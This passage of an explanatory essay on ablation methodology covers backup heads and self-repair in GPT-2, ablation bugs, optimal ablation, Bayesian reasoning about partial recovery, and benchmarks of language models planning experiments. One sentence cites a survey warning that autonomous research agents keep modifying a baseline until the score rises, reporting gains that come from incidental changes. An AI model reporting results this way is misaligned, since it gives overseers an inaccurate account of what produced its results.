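The same study contains an interaction that no change of scale could remove. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone did. The other heads raise the margin when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it isn't, so it makes little sense to assign them a share of the score.

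### Heads that take over

Removing part of a trained network can change what the remaining parts do. In *self-repair*, other components compensate for the loss, and a part that matters a great deal can look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this for three name movers and eight heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified as their backups. These are the margins when they set the outputs of one or both groups to zero:

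| Margin for the right name | Backups removed | Backups present |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers removed | 1.27 | 2.29 |
| Name movers present | 2.27 | 2.57 |

Taking 1.27 as the baseline, the two groups together are worth 1.30. Adding only the name movers recovers 77 per cent of that, and removing them from the full model loses 22 per cent. These figures are very close to those in the invented redundancy table. The Shapley values, 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups, do not show that the model can do nearly as well with either group missing.

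Two parts can be redundant without any repair if both always do the same work. To test whether the backups respond to the removal, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response matters, but other heads respond too. After the removal, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of all the remaining heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. Part of this second rise probably comes from heads that normally push against the right answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one such head began to help once the name movers were gone.

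To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the output changes when they remove a head from the intact model, then repeat the measurement in a model that already lacks the name movers. A head whose effect grows is a likely backup. In the algebra above, removing B lowers the margin by *b* + *c* when A is present and by *b* when A is absent, so the growth is −*c*. The actual score makes the same comparison using the size of the change in the model's whole output, not just the margin. When several heads are already missing, the change in another head's effect combines its interactions with every subset of them, so there is no need to measure each interaction separately.

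They judged the ranking by its *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for removing one head at a time and 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores computed on the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is damaged.

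The advantage is smaller than those figures suggest. Replacing each head's output with its mean instead of zero raised the ROC-AUC to 0.753 for single removal and 0.974 for conditional co-ablation. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates count as backups, even a ranking with a high ROC-AUC can have many heads that aren't backups near the top. The method's top eight contained only four of the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual heads in an intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless head. But measurements that compare heads with each other can do better. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads.

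The word "backup" may also cover several relationships. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined the four backups that behave most like name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Other backups did take over when the name movers were removed, and one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

Results beyond this circuit were weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary head on three sets of prompts each, and compared their score with a direct measurement of how much each candidate head repaired. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. They also tried the method on eight other models, using heads that continue repeated sequences. Removing the selected heads along with the primary ones did more damage than removing random heads in all eight. But selecting heads by single removal found more damaging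 ones in three of the models, and a gradient-based score did slightly better on average. Only GPT-2 small has a documented set of backups, so there is no figure comparable to the 0.941 for the other models.

### Did the right head go missing?

A two-by-two table is reliable only if each removal takes out the part it is meant to. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the audit that found five heads with effects well above those of random ones, grew out of a mistake in existing code. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's twelve heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's section before the mixing. The code zeroed a section of the same size after the mixing, when that section already contained something from every head in the layer.

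The program ran normally and produced plausible rankings, but they were almost unrelated to the correct ones. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model.

The audit also compared ways of scoring. GPT-2 small got none of 200 sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy in arithmetic. On a copying task it got 99.5 per cent right, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer avoids both problems. Because accuracy can't fall below zero, it can also show an interaction that isn't in the network. If removing A alone reduces accuracy to zero, removing B as well can't lower it further, so B appears to do nothing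 without A, whatever it contributes.

Measured this way, removing one of the five selected heads reduced performance on new copying problems by an average of 0.412 natural-log units, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The selected heads' effect on copying was also 0.139 larger than their effect on arithmetic, but about 8 per cent of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27 per cent of random sets matched or exceeded it.

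Controls like these guard against overestimating a head's contribution, but not against underestimating it. Ablating a head with a good backup would have only a small effect, so the head would never be put on the list.

### Missing information or a strange replacement?

Even a correctly placed ablation has two effects, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of what the component would have contributed about this particular input, and it is the only one of the two that measures the component's contribution. Spoofing is the effect of whatever replaces the component's output, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

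Li and Janson separate the effects of deletion and spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find it by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best one. Resample ablation uses a different value each time, but its average damage cannot be less than that of the best single value. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

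On the task with Mary and John, they measured how far each ablation moved GPT-2 small's predictions from those of the intact model. For the median component, ablating with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. Gong and colleagues' two-by-two table also uses zero ablation, so some of its 1.30 points may be damage from the same source.

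The best constant may still cause some spoofing, so the damage measured with it is an upper limit on the damage from deletion. The constant can also make a component look less important than it is. A constant chosen for one task can supply anything that is the same for every prompt in that task, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. If a component supplies only that signal, its measured importance under optimal ablation will be zero, even though the model couldn't do the task without the signal.

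## How far a partial recovery should change one's mind, and what to test next

A partial recovery can make one explanation more credible than another, but it seldom proves or refutes either. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the result would be under each explanation.

### Three explanations and two experiments

Suppose researchers find that random weights with the means and standard deviations of a pre-trained network recover 40 per cent of the benefit of pre-training. They are considering three explanations of that benefit:

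- *Scale only*: nothing matters except the means and standard deviations.
- *Richer statistics*: one larger set of statistics matters, which includes the means and standard deviations but also, say, how extreme the largest weights in each block are.
- *Separate contributions*: the scale of the weights and their arrangement each produce part of the benefit.

The *likelihood* of a result under an explanation is the probability of getting that result if the explanation is true. A *likelihood ratio* divides the likelihood under one explanation by the likelihood under another. A recovery of exactly 40.0 per cent would be improbable under any explanation, so it makes more sense to use the likelihood of a range, here 30 to 50 per cent.

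The likelihoods in this example are assumed. If scale were all that mattered, the random weights should have recovered nearly all of the benefit, so a result in this range gets a likelihood of only 0.05, which allows for noise, a bad learning rate or damage done by the substitute. The other two explanations, richer statistics and separate contributions, both predict a partial recovery, so each gets 0.40. The likelihood ratio of richer statistics to scale only is 0.40/0.05, or 8, so the result is fairly strong evidence against scale only. The ratio of richer statistics to separate contributions is 1, so the result does not distinguish between those two.

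To turn this into probabilities, the researchers need a *prior* for each explanation, which is how probable they thought it before the experiment. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability afterwards:

posterior = prior × likelihood / sum of (prior × likelihood) over all the explanations

With a prior of one third for each explanation, the posteriors are about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

The researchers now build a complementary substitute, which keeps the arrangement of the trained weights but resets their scale. They shift and stretch each block until its mean and standard deviation match the defaults, so the largest weights remain the largest and stay in place. Suppose this network recovers between 40 and 60 per cent of the benefit. That result would be unlikely if only scale mattered (a likelihood of 0.1) or if the benefit required the whole richer set (0.2), but fairly likely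 if arrangement contributed separately (0.6).

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood, first experiment | Posterior | Likelihood, second experiment | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale only | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Richer statistics | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Separate contributions | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

If the recovery had fallen outside the 40 to 60 per cent range, the final posteriors would have been 0.09, 0.61 and 0.30, with richer statistics ahead. The second experiment was worth running because either outcome would have changed the ranking. Repeating the first experiment with a hundred more seeds would have measured the 40 per cent recovery more precisely but left richer statistics and separate contributions tied.

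### What happens when the assumptions change

Someone who suspects that the random weights did some harm of their own might raise the likelihood for the scale-only hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.20. Its posterior after the first experiment would then be 0.20 instead of 0.06, which is lower than one third but hardly a refutation.

The update from the second experiment depends just as much on the assumed likelihoods. If the richer statistics were mainly about extreme weights, most of them would survive a change of scale, and a likelihood of 0.5 would be more reasonable than 0.2. The final posteriors would then be 0.01, 0.45 and 0.54, making separate contributions only slightly more probable than the next explanation.

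The first likelihood for richer statistics, 0.40, is arguably also too high. Until someone names the statistics, this explanation is compatible with almost any fraction. If its probability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the likelihood of a recovery between 30 and 50 per cent is 0.20. Supporters of the explanation can justify a higher number only by saying which statistics they mean and why those should produce a recovery of this size.

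Multiplying the two sets of likelihoods also assumes that the two results are independent under each explanation. They aren't quite independent if both fractions use the same baseline runs, since a baseline that scored poorly by chance would inflate both. New baseline runs for the second experiment would mostly solve this.

An explanation that nobody listed is harder to deal with. Perhaps the default initialization is so poor that many unrelated changes to the weights would improve it, much as smaller embeddings did in Stern and colleagues' experiments. Suppose this explanation fits both results as well as separate contributions does, and all four explanations have a prior of one quarter. The final posterior for separate contributions then drops from 0.74 to 0.42, the same as for the new explanation. But the second experiment still favours separate contributions over richer statistics by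 three to one, because that ratio involves only those two explanations. A paper is therefore more useful if it reports its results and assumed likelihoods rather than only posteriors, because readers can then use their own priors and add explanations the researchers missed.

### Designs that separate the rivals

An experiment discriminates between explanations only if they give its results different probabilities. These designs each test a different rival to the explanation that the researchers prefer:

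| Design | What the researchers do | Rival that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matching in graded steps | Match the means and standard deviations, then every value, then chosen patterns | The first substitute matched too few statistics |
| Complementary substitutes | Keep scale and destroy arrangement, then do the reverse | The discarded property is useful by itself |
| Crossing two factors | Test neither, each alone and both | The effect of one factor depends on the other |
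| Matching an irrelevant property | Build an equally elaborate substitute that matches something unimportant | Almost any change to the baseline would help |
| Retuning every arm | Search for good settings separately for the baseline, the substitute and the full system | The settings happened to suit one of them |
| Changing the model or task | Repeat the comparison elsewhere | The result is a quirk of one model or benchmark |
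| Stating predictions beforehand | Write down the range expected under each explanation | The researchers fitted the explanation to the result |

Researchers using graded steps look for the point at which the gap closes, though in several small networks it stayed open even when shuffling preserved every weight's value. They need a rule for "closed", because a difference may not be statistically significant simply because there were too few runs. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin in advance, such as one point, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference lies within it. With that margin, an interval from −0.6 to 0.8 would pass, but one from −3 to 4 would not, even though it includes zero.

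Krishnamachari also gives a rough formula for the number of seeds. If both arms use the same seeds, then an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference takes about

8 × (standard deviation of the paired differences / difference to detect)²

With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 8 seeds and detecting a 1-point gap takes 32. Checking whether a substitute recovers the last few per cent of a benefit therefore takes many more seeds than checking whether it has any effect.

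Crossing factors takes many more runs as their number grows. Five on/off factors have 32 combinations, which may be why researchers so often vary one factor at a time. That takes only six runs but cannot detect an interaction. Krishnamachari suggests *fractional factorial* designs, which test a structured subset of the combinations. With five factors, a well-chosen 16 of the 32 are enough to estimate every main effect and every two-factor interaction, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

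A substitute that matches an irrelevant property works like a placebo. In the worked example, the researchers could assign the trained standard deviations to the wrong blocks. If this network also recovered 40 per cent of the benefit, the match with the trained network would have had little to do with the first result. If it recovered nothing, the conclusion would be less certain, because the misplaced scales might have done harm.

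Retuning matters most when the arms differ in ways that affect training, as random and trained weights do. Testing five learning rates for each of four arms with five seeds takes 100 runs. Tuning with one seed and then running the best setting for each arm with five new seeds takes 40 runs, 20 for each step. The final seeds should be new because the setting chosen in tuning may have scored best by luck.

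Testing a different model or task can show that a result holds only in the original setting. For example, random rewards that helped Qwen lowered Llama's scores on the same benchmark. Researchers should choose the models, tasks and main metric before seeing the results. Otherwise they can try several of each and report the combination that suits them, perhaps without noticing. Krishnamachari advises listing every condition in advance and reporting all of them, including those where the method does not help.

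Written predictions also make the likelihoods harder to adjust afterwards. Outside forecasts could help, and language models can now provide rough ones. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), the predictions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, accounting for about half of the variance in the results. That is accurate enough to flag a result as surprising, but probably not to distinguish a likelihood of 0.2 from one of 0.4.

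### Does it matter why it works?

These tests take a lot of computing time, and an engineer may reasonably object that knowing what works is enough. If pre-training raises a score from 50 to 80, the product is better whether the reason is scale, arrangement or luck in the choice of defaults.

Some evidence suggests that research aimed purely at a higher score can go very well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave language models and human experts open-ended machine-learning problems and up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The models and experts chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This measure depends on a submission's score and computing time, and doesn't require anyone to explain why the submission did well. However,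 a researcher who has correctly worked out what caused the last improvement will presumably choose a better next experiment.

The objection is right for many decisions. A fair comparison of scores is enough to choose between two finished systems for the same job, and a removal test is enough to decide whether to drop a part. If a synthetic task recovers enough of the benefit of real text at a tenth of the price, a developer can use it without knowing whether it works the same way.

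Knowing the cause of a benefit helps a developer judge whether it will survive a change in conditions, such as using ten times as many weights or a different kind of data. It also helps in deciding what to build next. If only the scale of the initial weights matters, a formula for setting them could replace pre-training. If the network has learned a useful skill, it would be better to design tasks that teach that skill well. A paper that makes a claim about the cause also needs evidence about the cause, even if its authors only wanted a better score.

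Researchers who don't check what caused a gain can also fill a system with useless parts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns about AI systems that keep modifying a baseline until the score improves, because the gain they report may come partly from incidental changes to the code.

Researchers can limit the testing by stopping once all the remaining explanations would lead to the same decision. They can also choose their ablations more efficiently. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this for models of how cells respond to genetic changes. It first reproduces the published result, then favours the kinds of ablation that have earned the highest reward so far, where the reward is the size of the change in score minus a penalty for computing time. Across three codebases, it identified the critical components with 93.3 per cent accuracy.

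This reward suits an engineer who wants to know which parts must stay. It is a poor guide for choosing between explanations, because an ablation that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward, even if a leading explanation predicted a large drop. In the worked example, an unchanged score could be the most informative result.

### How well language models plan ablations

If language models could plan these experiments, researchers would have much less work to do. AblationBench (Abramovich and Chechik) tests this ability with two tasks. In the first, a model receives a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which a panel of three language models compares with those in the full paper. In the second, it receives a complete conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with the reviewers' requests.

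The best model tested, GPT-5.4, found 45 per cent of the target ablations on average, and about a third of its proposals matched a target. Ten doctoral students did much better on the first task, with an F1 score (which combines those two measures) of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Each student could choose from 15 papers, so they may have picked familiar subjects. A good proposal that isn't in the paper also counts as a miss, but this doesn't explain much of the gap, because only 7 of the 105 proposals that the researchers checked by hand were valuable additions.

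The models were better at proposing to remove a part than to modify one. Their modifications often only changed the value of a setting, when a meaningful replacement for the part would have been more useful. This is a serious weakness for studies of partial recovery, which depend on well-chosen substitutes.

The task was easier for the models in Zhao, Chen and colleagues' *AbGen* (2025) because the researchers specified which part to ablate. Human experts rated the best model's designs 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.80 for designs by other experts. The model's designs scored lowest on consistency with the rest of the study. An automated judge scored the model's and the experts' designs almost equally, so a researcher who relied on it to check a plan would have missed the difference.

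A plan can also name the right part and still measure its effect badly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, asked seven models for complete experimental plans and had one of them, GPT-5.2, mark all the plans, including its own. The best mark for ablations was 3.99 out of 5, but no model scored above 3 for its choice of datasets, baselines or metrics, which determine the recovered fraction as much as the substitute does.

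In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a familiar failure to control an experiment. They asked agents to investigate racial bias in medical predictions. The original study had removed every racial indicator from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. The agents were 2025 systems, and the strongest models have since improved a good deal at controlled comparisons.

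In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a budget for experiments on simulated systems and asked which variables directly affected an outcome. In the simpler, linear systems, 94 per cent of the errors that the researchers could trace came from how the experiments were designed rather than from misreading the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given experiments that held all the other variables fixed, but in 9 when the experiments let those variables respond. A budget 125 times as large raised the success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, but even then only 15 per cent of the attempts included a controlled experiment.

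OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments in a simulation without being told to and found the right causes every time. Three weaker models began to run them after reading a five-step procedure, and succeeded in 87, 73 and 40 per cent of cases. So the best models can now make controlled comparisons. But the simulation listed every variable in advance, whereas someone planning an ablation has to work out which properties of the original might matter.

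Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set ten models a problem much like the worked example. Each model had five experiments to discover which of 20 chemical mechanisms governed a simulated reaction, and after every experiment a program reported how well each mechanism fitted the data. All ten were good at using these reports to update their shortlists of mechanisms. The weaker models had more trouble choosing an experiment that would separate the mechanisms still on the list. In one case, two responses with the same shortlist proposed different experiments. One was to starve the reaction of its starting material, which should slow or stall it under one mechanism but not under two of its rivals. The other was to add some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it was meant to test.

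Models whose experiments got better marks also identified more mechanisms correctly, with a correlation of 0.92. Language models gave those marks, however, and one of the two human experts who checked them agreed only moderately. Telling the models to reason step by step made their predictions more specific but did not clearly make them more accurate.

### Three ways to report the same result

A paper could overclaim by describing Wu and colleagues' result with the statistics of the Set network like this:

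> The scale of the weights explains 39 per cent of the benefit of pre-training, and knowledge of language explains the rest.

This treats a recovered score as a share of the cause, then assigns the gap to something that the experiment never tested. It is also possible to claim too little:

> Random weights with matched statistics fell well short of pre-training on real text, so the scale of the weights is not why pre-training works.

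This wording treats evidence against a sole cause as evidence against any contribution, and it leaves out the part of the benefit that the random weights did recover. The evidence supports something longer:

> Averaged over six tasks, random weights with the means and standard deviations of the Set network recovered 39 per cent of the benefit of pre-training on real text, while the trained Set network recovered 65 per cent. The random weights' recovery ranged from about two-thirds on MTOP to slightly below zero on the chemistry task. Matching these statistics can therefore improve on the default initialization, even without the trained arrangement of the weights. The gap between the two averages suggests that the statistics are not the sole cause of the Set network's benefit, although a flaw in the random weights used as a substitute or unsuitable fine-tuning settings could also have produced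 it. We did not test how much these statistics contribute when the trained arrangement is present, or whether matching further statistics would close the gap.
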